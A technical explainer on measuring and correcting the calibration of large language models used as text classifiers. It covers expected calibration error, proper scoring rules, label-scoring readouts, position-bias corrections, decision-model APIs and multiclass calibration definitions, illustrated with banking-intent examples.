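# Calibration of Large Language Model Classifiers: Expected Calibration Error, Reliability Diagrams and Recalibration

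## What calibration means for a language model that classifies

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, and most classifiers also give every class a probability. Calibration is the agreement between those probabilities and how often the classes are correct. When a calibrated classifier gives its answers a probability of 0.8, about 80 per cent of them are right. Large language models now do much of this classification, often without training on the specific task, and people who use the output tend to act on the probability as well as the label.

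Sorting customers' messages to a bank is a typical classification task. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues, 2020) introduced BANKING77, a collection of 13,083 customer queries, each labelled with one of 77 intents. An intent is what the customer wants, such as reporting a lost card. Some intents are similar, such as those for a top-up that never went through and a top-up that went through and was then reversed. Some messages are also ambiguous without more context. The method in *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (2024) kept three intents as plausible for "How long will the transfer take?" The table below adds a fourth intent and gives each of the four an invented score.

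| Class | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| transfer timing | 2.0 | 0.61 |
| pending transfer | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| balance not updated after bank transfer | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| card not working | −1.0 | 0.03 |

A logit is the raw score a model gives a class. It can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Here e^2.0 is 7.39 and the four exponentials add up to 12.12, so the probability of transfer timing is 7.39/12.12, or 0.61. The four probabilities are positive and sum to one, and they form the probability vector for this message.

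The prediction is the class with the highest probability, here transfer timing, and the confidence is that class's probability, 0.61. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so accuracy describes a set of predictions and is the share that match their true labels.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most later work on neural networks uses. A classifier is perfectly calibrated when, for every p between 0 and 1,

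P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p.

A model meets this condition if, among all its predictions with confidence p, a share p is correct. The condition covers only the class that the model predicts, while stricter definitions also cover the probabilities of the other classes. It applies to predictions as a group, not to any one message. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) quotes the UK Met Office on the same point about rain. A dry day does not make an 80 per cent forecast wrong, but over many such forecasts it should rain on about 80 per cent of the days.

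Suppose a model makes 100 predictions, all with confidence 0.8. If 80 are correct, the model is calibrated at that level. If only 60 are correct, it is overconfident, because its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points. If 92 are correct, it is underconfident by 12 points. Chance alone moves the count by about four in either direction, so 77 correct answers would not be evidence of miscalibration. The same model can be overconfident at one level of confidence and underconfident at another. Underconfidence can create unnecessary work, because a bank that acts only on high-confidence predictions will pay staff to check messages that the model had already sorted correctly.

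### Calibration and accuracy

A classifier can be calibrated but useless. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives an example with seven pictures of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad. A model that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 is right seven times out of ten, as its confidence implies. If it also gives dogs 0.2 and toads 0.1, all its probabilities match the class frequencies, even though its output doesn't depend on the picture. Similarly, a model that classifies a bank's messages into 77 equally common intents could give every intent a probability of 1/77. It would be perfectly calibrated but right only 1.3 per cent of the time. Forecasters have long known this. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that the overall frequency of an event is always a reliable forecast of it, but that few people would find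 it informative.

The opposite failure is more common in practice. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested eleven open-weight language models on five text classification data sets, including BANKING77, without training them on any of the data sets. In one configuration, the largest Gemma model, Gemma 4 31B, was right on 80.2 per cent of inputs on average, but its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.190. The smaller Qwen 3.5 9B was right on 75.1 per cent, with an ECE of 0.053.

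For comparison with the first figure, a classifier with Gemma's accuracy that gave every answer a confidence of 1 would have an ECE of 0.198. The size of Gemma's confidence therefore gave almost no warning of its errors. Ranking its answers by confidence still gave some warning. The probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one (the AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing) was 0.775.

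Part of the difference between the two models comes from how Cook and Song computed the class probabilities, since the best method varied by model. With one simple method for both, the ECE was 0.192 for Gemma and 0.138 for Qwen, so Qwen was still better calibrated despite being less accurate. But among the three Gemma models tested, the largest was the most accurate and, with that simple method, also had the lowest ECE. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to calibration, and the two have to be measured separately.

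### Negative log-likelihood, the Brier score and proper scoring rules

Two older measures score the probabilities directly, one input at a time. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called log-loss or cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class. For the message about the transfer, the NLL is about 0.5 if the true intent is transfer timing and about 1.5 if it is pending transfer. A lower NLL is better. It has no upper limit, and a single input whose true class got probability zero makes the average infinite.

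The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probability vector and the true label, written as one for the true class and zero for the others. If transfer timing is the true class, the example scores (0.61 − 1)² + 0.22² + 0.14² + 0.03², or about 0.22. If pending transfer is the true class, it scores about 1.0. The score ranges from 0 to 2.

Papers use the name differently, however. Some halve this quantity. Cook and Song apply it only to the confidence in the predicted class, which would give 0.15 for the example when transfer timing is the correct class. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, use a multiclass version on texts that express joy, sadness, anger or fear. Figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers report the same version.

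NLL and the Brier score are both strictly proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if, on average, no forecast scores better than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse. For example, a large batch of near-identical messages might be 80 per cent about transfer timing and 20 per cent about a pending transfer. A model that assigns these classes 0.8 and 0.2 has an expected NLL of 0.50. An overconfident model that assigns 0.99 and 0.01 has 0.93, and an underconfident one that assigns 0.6 and 0.4 has 0.59. All three models predict the same class, so their accuracy is the same, but only the true probabilities minimise expected NLL. ECE lacks this property, because a model that always predicts the overall class frequencies also reaches its best value, zero.

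A proper score measures both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart by giving different probabilities to inputs from different classes. Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with ten inputs and three classes. Their model gives four inputs the vector (0.9, 0.1, 0), of which three belong to the first class and one to the second. It gives the other six (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), of which one belongs to the first class, three to the second and two to the third. The Brier score is 0.71. Replacing each vector with the class shares in its group, (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (1/6, 1/2, 1/3), lowers the score to 0.52. The difference of 0.19 was due to poor calibration. The remaining 0.52 is there because the model gives identical vectors to inputs from different classes, and no adjustment of those vectors can separate the inputs.

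*Calibeating* (2022) gives a starker example, in which it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster predicts a 100 per cent chance of rain on odd days and 0 per cent on even days, while another predicts 50 per cent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their halved Brier scores are 0 and 1/4. The difference is entirely due to the first forecaster's ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

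Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score splits up this way for any finite number of classes. A model with a lower NLL than another may therefore still be worse calibrated, if it is good enough at telling cases apart. NLL and the Brier score are good measures for choosing a model overall, but a measure of calibration is also needed to check whether the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence are right about 80% of the time.

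### Acting on the probabilities

Software that uses a classifier often applies a confidence threshold. It might accept the model's answer when the confidence is at least 0.9 and otherwise pass the message to a person. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) examines such a rule with Laya, a decision model, which takes a question and a closed list of options and returns a probability for each option instead of text. On 270 questions with eleven or more options, Laya's average confidence was 0.947 and its accuracy was 72.2 per cent. An operator who trusted the confidence would expect about 5 wrong answers in 100 and would get about 28. These errors don't make the software crash, so the operator may not notice them for a long time. The test questions were synthetic and were labelled by another language model, so the exact size of the gap for real customers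 is uncertain.

Calibration matters when someone relies on the confidence value itself, for example to claim that at most one in ten labels will be wrong. It doesn't matter when only the order of the confidences is used, as when a team can check 200 messages a day and always takes the 200 with the lowest confidence. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, found that for every model, setting aside the least confident half of the items worked better than setting aside a random half. A correction that lowered all the confidences but kept their order greatly improved calibration and could not change that result.

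With two possible actions and calibrated probabilities, the best threshold depends only on the costs. Silva Filho and colleagues give the example of a false alarm that costs four times as much as a miss, where one should act only above 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A bank may face the opposite case, where blocking a card needlessly costs 1 unit and leaving a stolen card open costs 9. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so a message with probability 0.2 for "compromised card" justifies a block even if another intent is more likely. Blocking has an expected cost of 0.8, and waiting has one of 1.8. But if only 5 per cent of such messages really come from holders of compromised cards, blocking costs 0.95 on average and waiting 0.45, so waiting would have been the better choice. This decision uses the probability of a class that the model did not predict, so calibrated confidence in the predicted class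 is not enough.

### Training, calibration and test sets

Training, recalibrating and testing a classifier takes three separate sets of labelled examples. The training set is used to fit the model. The calibration set, which many papers call a validation set, is used to fit a recalibration, a correction that adjusts the trained model's probabilities without changing the model. The test set is used to measure the result, and nothing in it may influence the earlier steps.

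Overconfidence is hard to detect on the training set. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the NLL by raising the confidence. High confidence then matches high accuracy on those examples, but accuracy is lower on new ones. Fitting the correction on the test set makes the error measured there too low, because the correction adapts to the chance features of that sample.

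Published data sets do not always come with all three parts. BANKING77 had only a training set and a test set, so *Example-Driven Intent Prediction with Observers* (2020) set aside part of the training data for validation. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) uses the full arrangement for language models, fitting its correction on a held-out calibration split and computing every measure on a test set not used for fitting.

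A language model that classifies without task-specific training needs no training set from its user, but it still needs the other two sets. Cook and Song point out that they cannot know whether their models were trained on the public test sets. If they were, both accuracy and calibration may be better on BANKING77 than on a bank's own messages.

### From rain forecasts to neural networks

The study of calibration began with weather forecasts. In 1920 Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability and checked how often it rained in each group. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts of 40 to 49 per cent, or 53 per cent of the time. Brier published his score for weather forecasts in 1950, and by the late 1960s statisticians were using the term "proper scoring rule". In machine learning, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated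 probabilities on tasks with two classes. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced ECE in 2015 in a paper on correcting probabilities with bins. Two years later Guo and colleagues reported that neural networks, which had become larger, were no longer well calibrated. They used ECE as their main measure and proposed temperature scaling, which corrects probabilities with a single number. Researchers have since found many faults in ECE, but Pavlovic observes that it is still widely used, and researchers still used it in the tests of language-model classifiers from late 2026.

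## Getting a probability for each class from a language model

A language model gives a probability for every token that could come next in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Someone sorting a bank's messages by intent has to turn these token probabilities, or the text that the model writes, into a probability for each intent. The procedure for doing this is called a readout, and there are several.

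The choice of readout affects calibration. *AnyJev Technical Report* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied seven readouts to the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 46,320 questions with closed lists of options. The ECE ranged from 0.042 to 0.148 and the accuracy from 59.0 to 68.0 per cent, so an ECE describes a model together with a readout.

### Label scoring

Label scoring reads the class probabilities from the tokens that name the classes. In its simplest form it has four steps:

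1. Write a prompt with the message, the question and the list of options. Put a one-token label, such as a letter, in front of each option and tell the model to answer with the label only.
2. Run the model once over the prompt (a forward pass) and read the probabilities for the next token, without generating any text.
3. Keep the probabilities of the label tokens and discard the rest.
4. Divide each one by their sum, so that they add up to one.

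The table applies these steps to the message "How long will the transfer take?", with invented token probabilities.

| Label | Class | Token probability | Class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | transfer timing | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| B | pending transfer | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| C | balance not updated after bank transfer | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| D | card not working | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| | all other tokens | 0.10 | |

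The probabilities of the four labels sum to 0.90, so the class probability of transfer timing is 0.54/0.90, or 0.60. Applying the softmax to the four label logits alone gives the same result, because the total over the whole vocabulary cancels out. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) uses this restricted softmax with the letters A to P.

The sum of 0.90 is the answer mass, the share of probability the model assigned to the label tokens. If the four labels had token probabilities of 0.0054, 0.0027, 0.0007 and 0.0002, the class probabilities would be the same, but the answer mass would be 0.009. The model would then almost certainly write something other than a label, and the ratios between such small numbers may have little to do with the message.

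Zhang and colleagues found a fault of this kind with gpt-oss-20b. This model's prompt format has another marker between the start of the assistant's turn and the answer, and their prompt stopped before it. The answer mass was 0.000, but the predicted classes still looked plausible, so checking the answers alone might have missed the error. They now check the answer mass before the accuracy and exclude any model whose mass is too low. In a two-option test, they excluded three models for this reason, including one with an answer mass of 0.408.

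A high answer mass means only that the model would answer in the expected format. In one test on 20 banking intents, all eleven models had an answer mass above 0.99, but their average ECE was 0.251.

### Long class names and long lists

Another method is to score the class names themselves. The probability of a name with several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Software usually adds the logarithms instead, because products of many small numbers become too small for a computer to store. If "pending" has a probability of 0.3 and "transfer" has a probability of 0.9 after it, the name "pending transfer" has a probability of 0.27, or a log-probability of −1.31.

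Scoring names in this way puts some classes at a disadvantage. Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, so a name like "balance not updated after bank transfer" tends to score lower than a shorter one. Different wordings of the same answer also split its probability. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the card being faulty, split equally between "card not working", "broken card" and "faulty card". If only one of these is a listed class name, that class gets 0.2 and scores lower than "pending transfer" with 0.3. Using arbitrary letters as one-token labels avoids both problems, because the labels all have the same length and no synonyms.

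Letters can label only 26 options, however, and BANKING77 has 77 intents. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, number the options in square brackets instead. They tell the model to answer with a bracketed number, and they start its answer with "Best answer: [", so the model only has to complete the number and close the bracket. The score of option 12 is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in "12]", and a softmax over all the scores gives the class probabilities.

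The closing bracket distinguishes option 1 from option 12. Suppose a model splits numbers into digits and assigns a probability of 0.5 to 1 as the first digit. After that digit, it assigns 0.6 to the closing bracket and 0.3 to the digit 2. Option 1 then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, and option 12 has 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 if the bracket is certain to follow the 2. Without the bracket, option 1 would have a probability of 0.5, which includes the probability of options 10 to 19.

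The software processes the prompt once and then scores all the numbers in parallel, which takes one to three more short steps even for CLINC150, an intent data set with 151 classes. The number of steps depends on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, while Phi-4's keeps numbers of up to three digits whole. Some tokenizers also add an extra token when they process "12]" on its own, so Li and Wagle tokenize the prompt and the number together and take the number's tokens from the result.

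With this readout, Qwen3.5-4B chose the correct intent out of 77 for 69.0 per cent of the messages in the BANKING77 test set, without training on the task. It was about as accurate, at 68.5 per cent, when it wrote the number as text. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 22.2 per cent. On the 231 public questions of JevBench, a benchmark for choosing from closed lists, the larger model's ECE was 0.057 and the smaller one's was 0.278.

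Numbers don't seem to give much better probabilities than letters when the list is short enough for both. SemIf, an open-source system that uses letters with the same Qwen3.5-4B, had an ECE of 0.061 on JevBench. It was 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the numbered readout on six larger benchmarks, but the two systems' prompts also differ in other ways. Geuter and colleagues tested both on Gemma 4 31B, where numbers scored 80.5 and letters 79.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy and calibration. They chose letters because letters need only one forward pass.

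Another approach is to ask about each option in a separate prompt. This works for any number of options, but the model cannot compare them. On JevBench, Li and Wagle report an accuracy of 76.2 per cent for a system that does this and 81.4 per cent for their own, with the same underlying model. Zhang and colleagues tried keeping all the options in one prompt while preventing them from influencing each other inside the model. On a task with 18 options, accuracy fell from 63.3 to 4.2 per cent, below the 5.6 per cent expected from guessing. Models evidently need to process the options together, which requires putting them in some order.

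### Label prior and position bias

A model may favour some labels whatever the message says, such as "Yes" over "No" or early letters over later ones. This is the label prior. It may also favour some positions in the list, which is position bias. If A is always listed first, its advantage can come from the letter, the position or both. Zhang and colleagues measured the combined effect by reversing the list of options. With 20 banking intents, this changed the predicted class for 32.8 per cent of the messages, averaged over eleven models. They call this share the order-flip rate.

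AnyJev, their open-source software, has a correction for each bias. Neither one changes the model.

To correct for the label prior, AnyJev averages the class probabilities at each label over many messages. It divides each new probability by that average raised to a power α, then rescales the results to sum to one. An α of 0 changes nothing, and an α of 1 divides by the full average. If labels A to D have averages of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the study's setting of α = 0.75 changes the probabilities in the table above from 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 to about 0.52, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.05. Computing the averages requires no correct answers, but the researchers chose α = 0.75 by comparing settings on questions with known answers.

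This correction assumes that the classes are about equally common. If 40 per cent of a bank's messages are about transfer timing, a high average for that class is partly correct, and dividing by it removes useful information. This seems to have happened with the 46,320 questions mentioned earlier. On the yes/no questions among them, always giving each question's more common answer would have been right 73.6 per cent of the time. The correction lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on these yes/no questions from 81.4 to 74.6 per cent, and its accuracy on all questions from 68.0 to 65.0 per cent. Its ECE nevertheless improved from 0.049 to 0.042.

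One can also estimate the prior from inputs with no content, such as an empty text or "N/A", so that real class frequencies don't affect it. But at the same α, this estimate did even worse, with an accuracy of 62.1 per cent and an ECE of 0.112.

To correct for position bias, AnyJev repeats the question with the list of options rotated. Each rotation moves the first option to the end of the list, while the labels stay in place. With K options there are K rotations, so each option appears in each position exactly once. AnyJev averages each option's log-probabilities over the rotations and applies a softmax to the averages.

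The average removes the bias exactly if the bias is additive. Suppose that the logit of option i in position j is c(i) + b(j), where c(i) depends on the message and b(j) is a bonus for whatever option stands in position j. In rotation t, the log-probability of option i is then

log q(i, t) = c(i) + b(position of i in rotation t) − log Z(t),

where Z(t) is the total by which the softmax divides. Over all K rotations, option i receives each of the bonuses b(1) to b(K) once, so its average bonus is the same as that of every other option. The average of log Z(t) is also the same for all options. The averaged log-probability is therefore c(i) plus a constant, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax. The result is the softmax of the c(i), as if there were no position bias. The bonus b(j) can include the effect of the label in position j, so an additive label prior cancels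 too.

For example, take two options with c = 1 and c = 0, and a bonus of 0.8 for being listed first. The option with c = 1 has a probability of 0.86 when it is first and 0.55 when it is second. Averaging the log-probabilities and renormalizing gives 0.73, the value without position bias. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.70.

### How well the corrections worked

Zhang and colleagues tested these corrections on eleven instruction-tuned models from six organisations, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. One task used 20 of the intents in BANKING77, and another used the 20 classes of 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. Each model classified 300 items per task. The table gives averages over the eleven models.

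| | 20 banking intents | 20 newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | | |
| Raw label scoring | 66.5% | 60.9% |
| With rotations | 73.7% | 66.8% |
| With rotations and prior correction | 75.2% | 67.5% |
| **Order-flip rate** | | |
| Raw label scoring | 32.8% | 33.4% |
| With rotations | 13.8% | 18.3% |
| **ECE** | | |
| Raw label scoring | 0.251 | 0.276 |
| With rotations and prior correction | 0.223 | 0.285 |
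| With a temperature as well | 0.088 | 0.099 |

The rotations raised accuracy and lowered the order-flip rate for every model on both tasks. The small SmolLM2-1.7B gained the most. Reversing the list of banking intents had changed 86.7 per cent of its answers, and the rotations raised its accuracy from 40.7 to 66.7 per cent. Qwen3-32B gained less, from 72.0 to 77.7 per cent. The study gives no confidence intervals, but if the rotations made no difference, the chance of an improvement in all eleven models would be about 1 in 2,000.

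The order of the list still mattered after the correction, so the bias in real models is not purely additive. This may be because rotating a list mostly leaves the same options next to each other. In four combinations of model and task, the average was 0.3 to 2.3 points less accurate than the best rotation and 3.5 to 9.3 points more accurate than the worst. Averaging is useful because it doesn't require knowing in advance which order is good.

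Removing the biases did little to improve calibration. On the banking intents the ECE fell only from 0.251 to 0.223, and on the newsgroups it rose slightly. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen along with their accuracy, by about 6 points on the banking intents. Most of the improvement came from the temperature, a single number fitted on labelled examples, which brought the ECE down to 0.088. Anyone who needs calibrated probabilities from label scoring should therefore expect to label some data.

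Together, the corrections also made the confidence more useful for deciding which answers to accept. The study reports the share of messages each model could answer, starting with its most confident answers, before more than 5 per cent of the answers were wrong. Averaged over the eleven models, this share rose from 8 to 37 per cent on the banking intents, but only from 12 to 19 per cent on the newsgroups, where some models got worse.

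Rotations matter less for short lists. On JevBench, where questions have 3.6 options on average, they made no measurable difference to accuracy. For long lists they take a lot of computation, since 20 options need 20 forward passes. AnyJev can stop early when the leading option is far enough ahead in the averaged log-probabilities. On an 18-option task, this took 7.3 passes on average and gave the same answer as running all 18 for 98.7 per cent of inputs. The study reports agreement and accuracy for this shortcut but not calibration.

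### Confidence from written answers

Label scoring needs the probability of every label. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read them all, but a company that offers a model over the internet decides what to return. OpenAI's API reference describes completions that can include the probabilities of alternative tokens at each position. However, *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) notes that online services often limit these probabilities, even for open-weight models. If a service returns only the few most likely tokens, most of 77 labels will be missing. The alternatives need different things from the provider:

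| Method | What the provider must return | Requests per message | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label scoring | Probability of every label token | 1, or K with all rotations | Probability for every class |
| Stated confidence | Text | 1 | Usually one number, for the chosen class |
| Agreement between samples | Text, generated with some randomness | Several | Share of answers for each class |
| Decision model | Probability of every option | 1 | Probability for every class |

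Stated confidence is a number that the model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models trained with human feedback, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. On three question-answering benchmarks, the stated numbers were typically better calibrated than the models' token probabilities and often cut the ECE by about half. Those models are now old, and the benchmarks didn't involve sorting messages into a long list of classes. Stated confidence may still be poorly calibrated even when it is better calibrated than token probabilities, and *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes it as prone to overconfidence.

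Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and count the answers. If 8 of 10 answers are "transfer timing", that class gets 0.8. This estimate is coarse. Ten samples can only give multiples of 0.1, and when the long-run share is 0.8, the standard error is 0.13. A hundred samples would reduce it to 0.04 but would take ten times the compute. Any class that never comes up gets a probability of zero, so the NLL becomes infinite if that class is correct even once.

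The confidence from sampling also depends on how randomly the model generates its answers. With no randomness, all ten answers will usually be the same, and the confidence will be 1 whatever the message. At the normal level of randomness, if the model answers immediately with a label, the shares approach the probabilities that label scoring gives with one forward pass, so sampling is just a slower way to get the same numbers. Sampling gives different numbers when the model reasons before it answers.

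Agreement measures how consistent a model is, and a consistent model can still be wrong. Mbacke and colleagues therefore feed stated confidence and agreement into a small classifier, which they train on labelled queries to predict whether an answer is correct. This method requires labelled data but no access to the model's internal probabilities.

### Reasoning before the answer

Plain label scoring reads the answer before the model has written anything, so the model has no chance to reason. Li and Wagle also let the model reason first. Their software cuts the reasoning off at a fixed number of tokens, adds "Best answer: [" and scores the numbered options as before. Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on JevBench rose from 81.4 per cent without reasoning to 94.8 per cent with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. Up to 256 tokens brought no significant gain, because the model used them to restate the task.

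If the model reasons before it answers, the label probability is conditional on that particular piece of reasoning as well as on the message. Li and Wagle found that the final readout consistently matched the option that the reasoning had reached. If the reasoning ends with "so this is about transfer timing", the label for that class is almost certain to follow, whether or not the conclusion is right.

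Much of the uncertainty is then about which conclusion the reasoning will reach. The probability of a class given only the message is an average over all the reasoning that the model might write:

P(class | message) = Σ P(reasoning | message) × P(class | message, reasoning).

Suppose a model would conclude "transfer timing" in 7 out of 10 attempts and "pending transfer" in the other 3, each time giving its chosen label a probability of 0.99. Any single attempt gives a confidence of 0.99, but the probability of "transfer timing" averaged over all attempts is about 0.70. Estimating that average requires sampling several responses, each with its own reasoning.

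A correction fitted to the probabilities of immediate answers may not suit answers given after reasoning, because the two sets of probabilities differ. Geuter and colleagues let their models reason only when the confidence of the immediate answer falls below a threshold. They then average the log-probabilities from before and after the reasoning, and fit separate temperatures for these averages.

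### Decision models

Decision models such as Laya give the user a probability for each class without any of this work. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) defines them as doing so in a single forward pass. The user supplies the options with each request, whereas a conventional classifier's classes are fixed during training.

Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, made this kind of model popular. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) attributes Jev's performance to a new architecture and a training method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. Other developers can use the model only over the internet, and its weights and training data are not public, so outsiders can test the probabilities but cannot check how the model produces them.

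Jev answers three types of question: a choice from a list, a yes/no question and a rating on an ordered scale. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) gives the example of a message from a customer whose payouts had failed three times in a week. Jev assigned the message to the billing team with a probability of 0.97. It gave a probability of 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day and 0.07 that the customer was asking for a refund. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a conventional language model, answered the same questions in sentences, without probabilities.

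OpenAI soon offered a similar service, the Decisions API, and announced its general availability on October 22, 2026 (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). According to Microsoft's *Use the Azure OpenAI Decisions API* (2026), it runs only on GPT-6 Luna and accepts images as well as text. Willison (2026), in *Release*, found its interface very similar to Jev's, with the same three types of question.

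There are also many open versions. *What Can't Jev Decide?* tested 23 configurations, most of them Qwen models further trained on decisions. Several others apply label scoring to an unmodified language model. The term "decision model" thus describes a system's inputs and outputs, and some of these systems may have the same label prior and position bias as any other form of label scoring. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) also score the option labels, but they first train the model to immediately give the probabilities it would otherwise reach after reasoning.

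TypeSafe says that a higher probability should mean a greater chance of being correct, and Liquid AI, another provider, promises "calibrated probabilities" (both quoted in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, 2026). There is some support for this in Jev's case, as *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found an ECE of 0.028 for its choices across 22 data sets. But calibration depends on the data as well as the model (*JEV versus LLMs*), so users still need to test it on their own messages.

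When they do, they should use the right number. Besides the probabilities, which it rounds to two decimals, Jev returns a separate "confidence" score. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) gives its formula as

(highest probability − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

where K is the number of options. The score is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option is certain. With four options and a highest probability of 0.61, it is 0.48. A perfectly calibrated model would look underconfident by 13 percentage points at that level if someone compared this score with its accuracy. With 77 options the difference would be less than one point, so the mistake would be easiest to make unnoticed on long lists and most harmful on short ones.

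## Choosing which kind of multiclass calibration to measure

A multiclass model gives a probability for every class, so an evaluator has to choose which of these probabilities to compare with the true labels. The ECE figures so far use only the highest one, the confidence. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, illustrate the limits of this choice with an image classifier for a self-driving car. One output gives 0.9 to "no creature", 0.1 to "person" and 0 to "animal". Another gives the same classes 0.9, 0 and 0.1. A test of confidence treats the two outputs as the same, but the car may need to prepare differently for a pedestrian than for an animal.

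### Four definitions

Let Y be the true class of an input, Ŷ the class the model predicts, and q the probability vector, in which q(k) is the probability of class k. There are four common definitions of calibration:

- Confidence calibration: P(Y = Ŷ | confidence = p) = p, for every p.
- Top-label calibration: P(Y = k | Ŷ = k, confidence = p) = p, for every class k and every p.
- Classwise calibration: P(Y = k | q(k) = p) = p, for every class k and every p.
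- Full calibration: P(Y = k | q = v) = v(k), for every class k and every probability vector v.

The definitions differ in how they group the inputs. For confidence calibration, all predictions with confidence 0.6 form one group. For top-label calibration, the messages predicted as "pending transfer" with confidence 0.6 form a separate group. For classwise calibration, a group might be all messages with a probability of 0.1 for "pending transfer". The model assigns most of these to another class. For full calibration, a group contains only messages with the same probability vector, such as (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the three classes must occur in those proportions within the group.

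The first definition comes from Guo and colleagues, who called it "perfect calibration". Vaicenavicius and colleagues (2019) pointed out that this name could cause confusion, because the condition is much weaker than full calibration. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues coined the term "confidence calibration" in *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019) and discussed it alongside full calibration and classwise calibration. The idea of classwise calibration came from a 2002 paper by Zadrozny and Elkan. Gupta and Ramdas added the top-label definition in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021).

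Many papers, however, write "top-label" when they mean confidence calibration. Gupta and Ramdas warned about this, but it has continued. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023) and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) both call confidence calibration "top-label confidence", and Wang's *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) calls it "argmax calibration". Full calibration is also called "canonical", "multiclass" or "distribution" calibration. The safest way to tell what a paper measured is to look at its formula. If only the confidence appears after the vertical bar, the paper measured confidence calibration.

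### Errors that cancel between classes

Suppose a model predicts class A for half its inputs and class B for the other half, always with confidence 0.6. It is right on 70 per cent of its A predictions and 50 per cent of its B predictions. Its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6, so confidence calibration holds exactly and the ECE is zero. But the model is underconfident by 0.1 when it predicts A and overconfident by 0.1 when it predicts B, so top-label calibration fails, with an average absolute gap of 0.1.

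Gupta and Ramdas give a more extreme example with two diseases. A model predicts one of the diseases for each patient, always with probability 0.6. It predicts each disease for half the patients, and is right for 20 per cent of the first group and all of the second. Confidence calibration holds here too, because overall accuracy is 60 per cent, but it doesn't tell a patient how often people with the same diagnosis and the same confidence really have that disease.

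Splitting a group by predicted class cannot reduce the average gap, because gaps in opposite directions no longer cancel. Gupta and Ramdas measured both errors for four neural networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and found that the top-label error was often two to three times the confidence error. Part of this difference probably comes from the smaller groups, because chance deviations are larger in them and also count as error.

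Results for one of these networks, a ResNet-50, suggest that the effect is real. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, accuracy was close to the average confidence of 0.545, but the network was right about 20 per cent of the time when it predicted one class and about 90 per cent of the time when it predicted another. Few pictures fell in this range, so these two figures are uncertain. Nearly 92 per cent of the 10,000 test pictures had confidence above 0.9. For these, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.01 overall but about 0.05 for one predicted class. The network predicted that class for roughly 800 pictures, so chance would usually produce a gap of only about 0.01.

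Some papers instead group inputs by their true class. In *Safety-Flag*, the content moderation benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.368 overall, 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, which it tended to flag wrongly. These figures help locate a model's errors, but even a calibrated model can score above zero on them. If 60 per cent of items are harmful and a model gives every item a probability of 0.6 for "harmful", it is calibrated under all four definitions. But its accuracy is 100 per cent on the harmful items and 0 per cent on the benign ones, so the gaps are 0.4 and 0.6. Someone using the model knows the predicted class but not the true one, so only the predicted class can help them judge how far to trust an answer.

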